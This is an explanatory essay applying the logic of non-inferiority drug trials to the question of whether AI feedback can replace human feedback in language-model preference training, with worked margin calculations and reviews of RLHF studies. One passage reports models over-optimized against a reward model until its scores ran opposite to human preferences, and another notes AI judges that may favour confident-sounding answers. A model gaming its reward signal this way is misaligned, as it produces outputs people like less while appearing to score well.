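# What evidence would show that AI feedback is non-inferior to human feedback for alignment

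## Human feedback, AI feedback and the logic of non-inferiority

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, or human feedback) trains a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF, or AI feedback) is the same training, except that another language model makes the judgments. AI judgments are much cheaper and faster to collect, which gives developers a reason to switch, but whether switching loses anything important is an empirical question.

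In medicine, a non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an established one. Researchers can use this design when the new drug has another advantage, such as being easier to take, and so may not need to be more effective. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, give the example of tuberculosis prevention, where investigators might accept slightly less benefit in exchange for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects. For language models, human feedback corresponds to the established drug (the active control), AI feedback to the new drug, and the model before any preference training to the placebo. This mapping is an analogy, and some parts of it fit better than others.

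### How preference training works

Training starts from a baseline model that developers have trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus and then, usually, to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers then sample two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label, and a typical RLHF project needs at least tens of thousands of them.

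Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer the model tries out, which is far more than people could supply by hand. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. Its input is a prompt with one answer, and its output is a single number. If the two answers in a pair get scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

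Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the model towards the kinds of answer that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the baseline. Nobody reads these answers during this process. Even under human feedback, the immediate reward comes from a model, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI*, and people's judgment enters only through the labels.

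AI feedback changes the labelling step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, uses P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) for the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x. AI feedback replaces this probability with an AI proxy, P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). The reward model and the reinforcement learning can stay the same.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe a concrete way to produce such a label in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They give an off-the-shelf language model instructions, the context and the two answers, numbered 1 and 2, and end the text with something like "Preferred Response=". They then take the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one. The result is a soft label, say 0.6 against 0.4, which carries more information than a bare choice. An answer can gain or lose just by coming first,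 especially with smaller models, so they run each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. They also try asking the model to write out its reasoning before it chooses.

Some versions of AI feedback change more than the labels. Lee and colleagues also test one with no reward model, in which the AI judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. That may well be a better method, but if it beat ordinary RLHF, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from replacing human judgments with AI ones and how much from dropping the reward model. A test of the substitution itself has to use the same baseline model, prompts, pairs of answers and training algorithm, and change only the labels.

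(Language models can also act as judges at the other end of the process, when researchers grade the finished models. That is a separate substitution. A study can train on AI labels and still have people do the grading, and a study that uses AI judges for both has a harder time showing that people would agree with the result.)

### Where AI feedback came from, and how common it is

The term RLAIF comes from Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Human oversight came from about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content. The researchers had it criticise its own answer against one of the principles and rewrite it, several times over, then fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites. In the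 second stage, this new model produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model provided the AI feedback by choosing the answer that better fitted a principle.

The founding example of AI feedback combined AI and human labels. Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness, kept their human labels for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both sets.

The Constitutional AI result also provides little evidence about what happens when only the source of the labels changes. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to models that Anthropic had trained on earlier human labels for harmfulness, but the new assistant had also gone through a critique-and-rewrite stage that the older models had not. The grading standard also differed from the one reflected in the older models' training labels. The people who supplied those labels had tended to reward evasive answers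 to harmful requests, while the people who graded the finished models had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Lee and colleagues state explicitly that the earlier work did not directly compare human with AI feedback. None of this counts against Constitutional AI as a method, since its designers wanted to get rid of evasiveness and did.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, says in *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course that people argued at first about whether AI feedback worked, and that it eventually became the default. He estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt and an AI label less than one cent, which makes the shift easy to believe. Capability also mattered in his account, because models only became reliable enough to supervise training data with the generation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

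*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives a different picture, in which most providers still depend heavily on human feedback and are not very open about the process. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Lambert also reports that the leading labs treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no study has mapped the balance between human and AI labels across all domains. Anthropic still trains with a constitution, now a much longer one, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as playing "a crucial role" in training. Lambert notes, however, that the techniques around it have shifted substantially since 2022. Most large developers probably use both kinds of label, in proportions that outsiders can't see. If so, the question is often whether AI labels can take over more of the work, or a particular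 domain, and the answer for chat may not apply to medical advice.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. He offers it as folklore, and it may not hold for every judge. The distinction still matters for what a trial should look for, because collecting more labels tends to average out random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge favors confident-sounding answers, the reward model learns that preference, and buying a hundred times as many labels doesn't remove it.

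### What a non-inferiority test rejects

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim that researchers go on holding unless the data count strongly against it. Write T for the performance of the test treatment (here, a model trained on AI feedback) and C for that of the control (a model trained on human feedback), with higher numbers better. In a superiority test the null hypothesis is "no better":

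T − C ≤ 0.

In a non-inferiority test it is "worse by M or more":

C − T ≥ M,

where M is the margin, a loss that researchers have decided in advance they would not accept. The US Food and Drug Administration lays out the procedure in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Researchers estimate C − T and put a 95% confidence interval around it. If the upper end of the interval lies below M, they reject the null hypothesis and declare non-inferiority. If the true loss were exactly M, they would make that declaration wrongly about 2.5% of the time. (European regulators subtract the other way round, T − C, and require the lower end of the interval to lie above −M. The rule is the same, but the signs can trip up anyone who reads both.)

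Researchers have to set the non-inferiority margin, M, before they see the confidence interval, because afterwards they could always choose one wide enough for AI feedback to pass. M can't exceed the whole effect of human feedback over the baseline, which regulators call M1. It is normally smaller, set at the largest acceptable loss (M2).

The reversal puts the burden of proof on AI feedback, which is presumed unacceptably worse than human feedback until the data show otherwise. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference between two treatments does not establish non-inferiority, though people often report such a result as evidence that the treatments perform alike. A small invented example shows why.

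Raters compare answers from a human-feedback model with answers from an AI-feedback model. The human-feedback model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer. A win rate of 50% means raters have no overall preference, and the amount above 50% measures how far the AI-feedback model falls behind. If the margin is five points, the human-feedback model's win rate must be below 55% for the AI-feedback model to count as non-inferior.

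In the first study, the raters make 100 comparisons and each model wins 50. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 40.2% to 59.8%. In the second study, the raters make 2,000 comparisons and each model wins 1,000. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, and the interval runs from 47.8% to 52.2%.

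Both studies found a win rate of 50%, and neither found a significant difference. But the first study's result is consistent with people preferring the human-feedback model nearly 60% of the time, which is far outside the margin. Only the second establishes non-inferiority. The FDA illustrates its rule with a similar pair of trials that both estimate a difference of zero, though only one shows non-inferiority. When the split is perfectly even, a study needs at least 385 comparisons for its confidence interval to fit inside a five-point margin.

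If a non-significant difference is taken as proof that two methods are equal, small studies are more likely to appear to show equality, because they often miss real differences. With ten comparisons, even eight wins to two is not a significant difference by the usual exact test. Lee and colleagues make this inference when they call their two models "equally preferred", since they explain in a footnote that the win rate did not differ significantly from 50%.

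Schumi and Wittes distinguish five possible outcomes of a non-inferiority trial. The table uses more invented results to show that all five can occur with the same five-point margin. The last column covers equivalence, a stricter standard that requires the whole interval to lie between 45% and 55%.

| Comparisons | Win rate of human-feedback model | 95% interval | Ordinary test finds AI feedback | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
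|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 46% | 43.8–48.2% | better | yes | no |
| 2,000 | 50% | 47.8–52.2% | not significantly different | yes | yes |
| 100 | 50% | 40.2–59.8% | not significantly different | not shown | not shown |
| 10,000 | 52% | 51.0–53.0% | worse | yes | yes |
| 2,000 | 56% | 53.8–58.2% | worse | not shown | not shown |

In the fourth row, AI feedback is demonstrably worse than human feedback but still passes, because the loss is smaller than the agreed margin. Anyone who finds that verdict unacceptable is objecting to the margin and would need a tighter one. The "not shown" verdict in the third row doesn't imply that AI feedback is worse, because the result there supports hardly any conclusion.

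These intervals assume that the comparisons are independent. If one rater makes fifty of them, or fifty of them share a prompt, the correct interval is wider.

### Better than nothing, or no worse than human feedback

A non-inferiority trial can support two different claims, which the European Medicines Agency separates in its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that was open for comment until May 2026. The first is absolute efficacy, meaning that the new treatment beats placebo, and the second is relative efficacy, meaning that it is not worse than the active control by more than an acceptable amount.

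In drug regulation, non-inferiority trials are usually used to infer that a new drug beats placebo. When a treatment prevents death or lasting injury, doctors can't ethically give patients a placebo instead, so researchers compare the new drug with the old one and infer from past trials how a placebo would have done. The FDA says that its methods show a new treatment to be effective, and that a treatment can pass without being as effective as the control, or even nearly so.

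Replacing human feedback requires the second claim. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a baseline model gives harmless answers to 60% of dangerous prompts, that human feedback raises this to 80%, and that AI feedback raises it to 66%. AI feedback has absolute efficacy because it improves on the baseline, but it provides only 6 of the 20 points that human feedback provides. A developer with no human labels might reasonably accept that gain, but one who stopped collecting human labels and relied on AI feedback instead would make the model less safe, and would need to know that beforehand. The EMA expects evidence of relative efficacy where patients must keep a defined amount of the old treatment's benefit to avoid serious, long-term or irreversible harm, and alignment training is at least partly meant to prevent harm of that sort.

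Having paid raters read answers from an untuned baseline model causes no harm, or at least far less than withholding a heart drug from patients. A trial of AI feedback can therefore include the baseline as a third arm and measure absolute efficacy directly, with an ordinary superiority test, instead of relying on historical evidence. The EMA considers this three-arm design the best scientifically, but notes that it is often hard to justify ethically in drug trials. Since the baseline is so easy to include, a finding that AI feedback beats it is fairly easy to obtain. The finding is useful because a treatment that does nothing can't adequately replace one that works, but it doesn't establish that AI feedback can replace human feedback.

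Neither claim amounts to equivalence. Equivalence requires the whole confidence interval to lie within a margin on both sides, so that the new treatment is neither much worse nor much better than the old. Non-inferiority is a one-sided test of whether the new treatment is much worse, which is why the first row of the table passes one test and fails the other. The difference matters to a drug company copying an existing medicine, but a large improvement from AI feedback would be welcome, so the one-sided test is the right one to use. A successful trial then shows only that AI feedback is not much worse than human feedback. The FDA warns that such a trial will only rarely justify calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar", and the warning applies with more force to language models. Two models can each have a 50% win rate with raters because they give much the same answers, or because one is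 more accurate and the other more pleasant to read.

### What the rule takes for granted

If AI feedback beat human feedback on the measure that mattered, much of the non-inferiority argument would be unnecessary. The EMA notes that a finding of superiority within a trial needs no assumption about how well the control worked in the past. It also needs no separate proof that the trial could distinguish good treatments from bad, because finding a difference shows that it could. A finding of non-inferiority needs both the assumption and the separate proof.

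Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference of a given size if there is one. If raters chose at random, every pair of models would have a win rate of about 50%, and with 2,000 comparisons even a terrible AI-feedback model would usually pass the non-inferiority test.

The constancy assumption is that the active control works as well now as it did in the past trials used to set the margin. If human feedback greatly improved the models of 2022 but improves today's models less, a margin based on the old results could be larger than the whole present effect, and a model that gained nothing from AI feedback might pass the non-inferiority test.

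Biocreep is the gradual loss of effect that can occur when researchers test each new treatment only against the last one they accepted. In an example from Schumi and Wittes, drug B is slightly worse than drug A, drug C is slightly worse than B, and C may end up less effective than a placebo. Successive AI judges could decline in the same way if developers checked each one only against its predecessor.

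## How much human feedback achieves and how much may be lost

A non-inferiority margin for AI feedback requires two numbers. M1 is the whole effect of human feedback, which has to be estimated from evidence. M2 is the largest acceptable loss of that effect, which somebody has to choose. Drug regulators have long used both, and a heart drug provides an example of the arithmetic.

### The margin for reteplase

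Streptokinase dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. When a newer clot-dissolving drug, reteplase, came up for approval, the FDA began with the old placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase. The pooled trials gave an estimated reduction in mortality of 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 2.1. To be cautious, the FDA used that lower bound as M1.

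Next, the FDA judged that a new drug of this type should not lose more than half of streptokinase's benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The INJECT trial then compared reteplase with streptokinase directly. Its confidence interval excluded an increase in mortality of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved reteplase.

The FDA is stricter about M1 than about M2. If a trial fails, even narrowly, to rule out a loss of M1, it gives no assurance that the new drug has any effect, and the FDA treats it like a failed placebo trial. If a trial narrowly misses M2, for example by ruling out a loss of more than 52% of the effect when the planned limit was 50%, the FDA may still accept the drug because the trial still shows that it works.

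The FDA says that feasibility is part of the reason for the 50% convention. Heart drugs often have small effects, and a trial that had to show that a new drug keeps much more than half of one would need an impractical number of patients. Antibiotics have large effects, and the usual margin for them is 10 to 15 percentage points. The 50% convention was therefore not based on finding out what loss patients would accept. The EMA's draft is stricter. It accepts a fraction of the control's effect as a clinical justification only if someone has considered what losing that fraction would mean for patients, and it calls it bad practice to pick a margin because a trial of feasible size could meet it. Comparisons between language models cost far less than a mortality trial, so there is even less excuse for borrowing the 50%.

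### Fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The reteplase calculation used the fixed-margin method, in which researchers turn the old trials' results into a single number before the new trial starts. In the alternative, the synthesis method, researchers specify only the fraction of the control's effect that the new treatment must keep, then combine the old and new data in one calculation, as if it all came from the same trial.

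Write P for placebo, SE_H for the standard error of the historical estimate of C − P, and SE_N for the standard error of the new trial's estimate of T − C. With the fixed-margin method and a margin of M1, the new treatment passes if

(T − C) − 1.96 × SE_N > −[(C − P) − 1.96 × SE_H].

Moving everything to one side gives

(T − C) + (C − P) − 1.96 × (SE_H + SE_N) > 0.

The first two terms add up to T − P, the new treatment's effect over placebo. The fixed-margin method therefore behaves like a test of T − P with a standard error of

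SE_H + SE_N.

The synthesis method uses the ordinary standard error for a sum of two independent estimates,

√(SE_H² + SE_N²),

which is always smaller. When the two errors are equal, the fixed-margin version is about 41% larger.

In an example from the EMA, the control beat placebo by 13 points in past trials, with a standard error of 1.53, and a new drug beat the control by 5 points in a new trial, with a standard error of 3.06. The fixed-margin and synthesis methods both give the new drug an estimated effect of 18 points over placebo, but the fixed-margin interval is wider, at 9.0 to 27.0 compared with 11.3 to 24.7.

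The FDA recommends the more cautious fixed-margin method for showing that a drug works at all, and accepts the synthesis method for showing that it keeps enough of the control's effect. In its draft, the EMA disagrees on the second use. It argues that a margin based on how much benefit patients can acceptably lose has to be an amount on the outcome scale, and the synthesis method doesn't produce one. The EMA's objection seems right in principle for AI feedback, because users learn very little from "at least 80% of the effect" until they know how large the effect is.

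Both methods depend on the constancy assumption. The fixed-margin method's larger standard error gives some protection if the control's effect has shrunk slightly, but little if the effect has halved.

### From a retained fraction to a win rate

Unlike mortality differences, win rates can't simply be added and halved. If model A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 90%, adding the excesses over 50% would give A a 115% win rate against C.

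Odds avoid the problem. A 75% win rate is odds of 3 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength, odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C by 27 to 1, or about 96% of the time. The logarithms of the odds add, which makes log-odds a natural scale for M1 and M2. Reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula to turn two scores into a probability, but they compare single answers rather than whole models.

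Suppose that human feedback beats the baseline 75% of the time. On the log-odds scale the effect is

M1 = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

If AI feedback must keep a fraction f of this effect, it may fall short of human feedback by (1 − f) × M1. Its lowest acceptable win rate in a direct comparison with human feedback is then

1 / (1 + exp[(1 − f) × M1]).

For f = 0.5, the floor on the AI-feedback model's win rate against the human-feedback model is 36.6%. A model at that floor is halfway between the other two, because it beats the baseline 63.4% of the time and loses to the human-feedback model equally often. For f = 0.9, the floor is 47.3%. The corresponding ceilings on the human-feedback model's win rate are 63.4% and 52.7%. In a real trial, the whole confidence interval would have to lie above the floor, and M1 would be a lower bound instead of a best estimate.

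The 50% convention looks much less reasonable in this form, because few people would say a model "loses nothing important" if raters prefer the other model nearly two-thirds of the time.

### What the early trials found

The well-known trials comparing models trained with human feedback to a baseline model date from 2020 to 2022. They are now mainly of historical interest because the models were very weak by present standards.

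In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their supervised baseline models learned to imitate summaries written by the original posters. For the human-feedback models, they collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the summaries from a human-feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

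Those two models were not compared directly, but their win rates against the same opponent imply a head-to-head result. A 61% win rate is odds of 1.56 to 1, and 43% is 0.75 to 1. The ratio of these odds is about 2.07 to 1, which implies a 67% win rate for the model trained with human feedback. Since the other model was much larger, the effect at equal size was presumably bigger.

Some of this effect may not be worth preserving. The human-feedback models wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between human feedback and supervised learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter models. An AI-feedback model that copied the length but lost some of the accuracy could keep a good share of M1. The supervised baseline was also at a disadvantage because the researchers could not afford to put as much labor into collecting high-quality human-written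 summaries as went into the comparisons. M1 therefore partly measures the effect of thousands of extra hours of human work, and spending those hours differently might have produced some of the same benefit.

The amount of training also matters. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized more strongly against an early version of their reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. A non-inferiority drug trial has to give the control at the dose used in the historical trials. A comparison with human feedback similarly has to match the amount of optimization, because a badly chosen amount can wipe out the benefit.

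In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report the trial closest to modern practice, in which they built OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised baseline 73.4% of the time (95% interval ±2 points).

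A more striking result is that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but this is the wrong figure for M1. It includes the effect of the example answers, which a developer could keep while replacing the preference labels. The 73.4% figure isolates the preference stage, more or less. (The final version also mixed in some of the original pretraining, which by the researchers' account made little difference to labeler preferences.)

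Under the method used for reteplase, M1 is the lower bound, 71.4%, or 0.91 in log-odds. Requiring AI feedback to keep half of that log-odds value would set its minimum at 38.8%, and requiring it to keep 90% would set the minimum at 47.7%.

Labelers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way as those who had, which is some evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned its own graders' preferences. But both groups came from the same vendors, and the researchers say their procedure aligns the model to a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and themselves.

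*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, uses Elo scores to summarize crowdworkers' choices between pairs of models they had talked with. Dividing an Elo difference by 174 gives log-odds, so a 100-point lead is a 64% win rate. The 75% effect in the example above is about 191 points, and keeping half of it means finishing no more than about 95 points behind human feedback. The paper also separates the crowdworkers' preferences from the ranking that the reward model produced on the same conversations. Only the crowdworkers' preferences are a suitable basis for M1, because the reward model's scores measure how well training achieved its objective.

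The InstructGPT data also provide a check on the Bradley-Terry conversion. Ouyang and colleagues trained two more models on FLAN and T0, which are public collections of language tasks. Against the supervised baseline, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. If odds multiplied as Bradley-Terry assumes, InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time and the T0 model about 88%. In direct comparisons it won only 78% and 79%, each plus or minus four points.

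The conversion missed by about nine points. One likely reason is that each model's strength varies from prompt to prompt, so no single number describes it. The error is serious because the floor for keeping half of a 75% effect and the floor for keeping 90% of it are only about eleven points apart. The indirect figure for the Reddit summaries may be similarly inaccurate. A trial can avoid much of the problem by having raters compare all three pairs of models directly.

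Sampling error is a smaller worry than whether an effect measured in 2022 is relevant to a model trained in 2026. Suppose that a new AI-feedback model won 46% of 2,000 comparisons against a model as good as InstructGPT. Combined with the 2022 result, this would put the new model's win rate over the supervised baseline at 66% or more by the fixed-margin method and 67% or more by the synthesis method, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

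### Whether the old effect still holds

There are good reasons to doubt that human feedback still improves models as much as it improved GPT-3. Baseline models are now far stronger, which leaves less for preference training to fix. Many of them have also been trained on text from other AI models that had often been through preference training themselves. These baselines therefore already have some of the effect of earlier human labels, much like a placebo group in which many patients have already had a weak dose of the drug.

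The FDA describes a similar problem with ACE inhibitors, a class of heart-failure drugs. They repeatedly reduced deaths when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Other effective drugs have since become standard, and it is unclear how much adding an ACE inhibitor to those drugs still helps.

The constancy assumption sometimes holds on one scale when it fails on another. In the streptokinase trials, deaths in the placebo group were falling as general care improved, so a fixed 2.1-point benefit was becoming implausible, while the proportional reduction looked steadier. The FDA switched to ratios for later drugs of this type. Log-odds may help in the same way when win rates come from different settings, but they can't help if the baseline already includes what models used to learn from human labels.

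There is little direct evidence from recent models. The most useful comes from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), although their paper, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, is about the damage that inconsistent labels do. They took two openly available models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions, and trained them further on human preference labels. They mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. An automatic grader then compared each model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4 on two benchmarks. One benchmark also reports a length-corrected score, so each model had three scores.

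DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,500 comparisons from 227 annotators, improved both models on all three scores. Llama's length-corrected win rate rose from 30.3% to 35.6%, and Qwen's from 49.1% to 50.8%. Converted as before, the six gains correspond to win rates of between 52% and 59% over the starting model, well below 73%.

After DPO on a second human-labelled dataset, HelpSteer2, five of the models' six scores were lower than before. Human feedback (the active control) therefore did slightly worse here than no DPO (the placebo).

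The same experiments also show that human feedback can still produce a large gain. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on the MultiPref labels with a different algorithm, SimPO, Qwen's length-corrected win rate rose from 49.1% to 73.1%. This implies a head-to-head win rate of 74%, as large as the InstructGPT effect. But Llama gained nothing on the other benchmark from SimPO and the same labels, and SimPO did badly almost everywhere with HelpSteer2.

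Other reasons for caution are that the models had at most 8 billion parameters, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and no person graded the answers. The starting models were already finished assistants, so the experiments measure the effect of adding more human labels, which may be much smaller than the effect of all of them. The results do show that the effect of human feedback can be large, small or negative depending on the labels, the algorithm and the test, so a developer cannot look up a single number for it.

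This can greatly change how much of the effect a margin preserves. The table applies the formula above to three possible effects. Its last column shows how much of each effect remains at the five-point margin from the earlier invented trials, which sets a floor of 45% for AI feedback.

| Human feedback's win rate over the baseline | Floor for AI feedback if it must keep half the effect | Floor if it must keep 90% | Share of the effect kept at a floor of 45% |
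|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (illustration) | 36.6% | 47.3% | 82% |
| 71.4% (Ouyang and colleagues, lower bound) | 38.8% | 47.7% | 78% |
| 56% (Huang and colleagues, Llama with DPO on MultiPref, length-corrected, indirect) | 47.0% | 49.4% | 17% |

Suppose a developer uses the 38.8% floor from the 2022 result, but human feedback now beats the baseline only 56% of the time. An AI-feedback model that wins 40% of comparisons against the human-feedback model would pass, given enough comparisons. By the same arithmetic, it would beat the baseline only 46% of the time. The developer would have shown non-inferiority for a model that people like less than the baseline, which has no preference training.

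The FDA lists large variation between past studies as a reason a non-inferiority trial may not be feasible. The EMA's draft says that a placebo arm can become necessary when the control's effect is too uneven to justify a margin easily. The effect of human feedback is that uneven, and a baseline arm is easy to add, so M1 should come from the trial itself. The old results can still help with planning. If the effect turns out to be as small as in the bottom row, the floor will be so close to 50% that the trial would have to be very large, and the more interesting finding might be that neither human nor AI labels are needed for that purpose.

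The study of inconsistent labels also bears on what counts as human feedback. Annotators often disagree, and the usual practice is to take a majority vote, which treats a 3–2 split like a 5–0 one. Huang and colleagues instead estimated each annotator's reliability and the best label for each pair, alternating between the two until the estimates settled. They then gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. Their procedure classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under majority voting, and dropped the ties from training. With the same annotators and the same DPO algorithm, Llama's score on the harder benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

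For a claim of relative efficacy, the EMA wants a new treatment compared with the most appropriate existing one, usually the best available. Comparing a carefully designed AI judge with human labels that were collected hastily and combined by a crude vote gives AI feedback an unfair advantage, as an underdosed control does for a new drug. Developers should take as much care over instructions, quality checks and aggregation in the human arm as in the AI arm.

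### Who decides what loss is acceptable

M2 has always been the contested number. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, argued that ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough, and complained of an "uncomfortable need" for a subjective decision about how much effect to preserve. Drug companies similarly objected that M2 was vague. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the FDA's final version offered no new definition.

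The industry's position makes some sense for showing absolute efficacy, but replacing human feedback requires evidence of relative efficacy, which requires an M2. EFSPI was still right that M2 is subjective, so it matters who chooses it.

Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, reviews several ways to constrain the choice of margin. Researchers can ask patients and clinicians for the smallest difference that would matter to them. They can also consider how large an improvement their field treats as worthwhile. Axelsson argues that researchers who think an improvement of a certain size is worth reporting would be irrational to dismiss a loss of about the same size.

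AI researchers would find this second test uncomfortable. The rise from 43.7% to 46.6% that Huang and colleagues report as a significant improvement is equivalent to a head-to-head win rate of roughly 53%. By Axelsson's reasoning, a loss that leaves AI feedback at 47% is already worth caring about. That is close to the 47.3% floor for keeping 90% of a 75% effect, and nowhere near 36.6%. The agreement between the two figures is partly luck, and the people who use a model may care about smaller or larger differences than the people who publish papers about it. Still, it is hard to see how a field that celebrates three-point gains could wave through a thirteen-point loss. (Tests of whether an AI judge can stand in for individual annotators have margins too, but those concern agreement between labels, not the quality of a trained model.)

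The harder question is whether the low price of AI labels justifies a larger M2. The FDA accepts a larger M2 when a new treatment has fewer serious side effects or some other important advantage.

In medicine, cost savings can help justify a non-inferiority margin. Leening and Mahmoud (2021), in *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, reviewed 59 recent non-inferiority trials in cardiology and argue that a new treatment's advantage must be either obvious, such as massive cost savings, or scientifically proven. They could identify some advantage of the new treatment in 41 of the trials, but only a minority of those explained why it justified a margin of that size. One trial tested a way of sending chest-pain patients home an hour sooner, with a margin that allowed almost three times as many missed heart attacks.

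The patients in that trial at least got the hour. A patient who takes a slightly weaker pill with fewer side effects gets both the benefit and the loss, and can decide whether the trade is worthwhile. With AI feedback, the developer saves money on labels, while users get the worse answers without having agreed to the trade.

Replacing human feedback to save money looks like a poor trade if quality noticeably suffers. At $10 a prompt, a high price in Lambert's estimate, ranking outputs for the 33,000 prompts used in InstructGPT would cost $330,000, or a third of a cent for each of 100 million users. Modern projects use more labels, and experts charge more, but even a hundred times the cost would be 33 cents per user. Avoiding a loss of quality that users noticed would probably be worth more to them than that.

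A better argument for counting cost is that the savings can reach users in other ways. Cheap labels let a developer cover languages and specialist topics for which human annotators are scarce, or update a model sooner, and they spare workers from reading disturbing material. But if cheap labels make the model better, for instance because the developer can afford more of them, the improvement will show up in the trial's results, and widening the margin as well would count it twice. For benefits that don't show up there, the EMA's draft suggests a sensible rule. Researchers may not use a supposed advantage to justify a wider margin when they plan the trial. They test for it separately, and whoever makes the final decision weighs it against any loss the trial found.

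Under that rule, lower cost to the developer should not change M2, though it is a good reason to run the trial. A developer might reasonably deploy a slightly worse model at a much lower price, as long as it says so and lets users choose, but that would not be evidence of non-inferiority.

The developer should therefore not set M2 alone, because it keeps the savings and knows which margin its model could meet. Users should have a say, and so should people the model could harm even if they never use it. Stiennon and colleagues made a similar argument about labelling in 2020. They wrote that people from affected groups should help define good behavior, because researchers' own labels are unlikely to be an appropriate standard where people disagree. To set M2, a panel could compare pairs of answers that differ by known amounts and judge when the difference starts to matter. The panel should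 do this before anyone sees the results, and it should know whether the margin applies to a single replacement or to one of several, because losses can accumulate.

### Separate margins for helpfulness and serious harm

A single win rate over ordinary prompts can hide rare failures, even serious ones. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand gives a model the chance to do serious harm, such as encouraging someone who is suicidal. If the AI-feedback model lost every one of those comparisons and tied the rest, its overall win rate would be 49.95%, which is within every margin discussed so far.

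Ouyang and colleagues had labelers record whether answers contained violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class, and most of these categories came up too rarely on customers' prompts to show significant differences between models. They had earlier asked labelers to judge whether answers were potentially harmful, but dropped the measure because it took too much guesswork about how people would use the output. So the best early trial of human feedback gives a fairly precise estimate of M1 for general preference and almost no estimate for the harms that people worry about most. InstructGPT also did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias. A non-inferiority margin defined as a fraction of the effect to be retained has no meaning where no effect has been demonstrated.

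Merging the outcomes into one score doesn't solve the problem. Leening and Mahmoud describe a trial of patients with new coronary stents, in which doctors halved the dose of an anti-clotting drug to reduce bleeding. The main outcome combined clots and bleeding, and the lower dose did better on it only because patients bled less. For clots alone, which the drug is supposed to prevent, the data could not rule out a 45% increase, which was more than the trial's margin allowed. An overall preference score has the same weakness, because pleasant answers to many easy questions can outweigh dangerous answers to a few hard ones.

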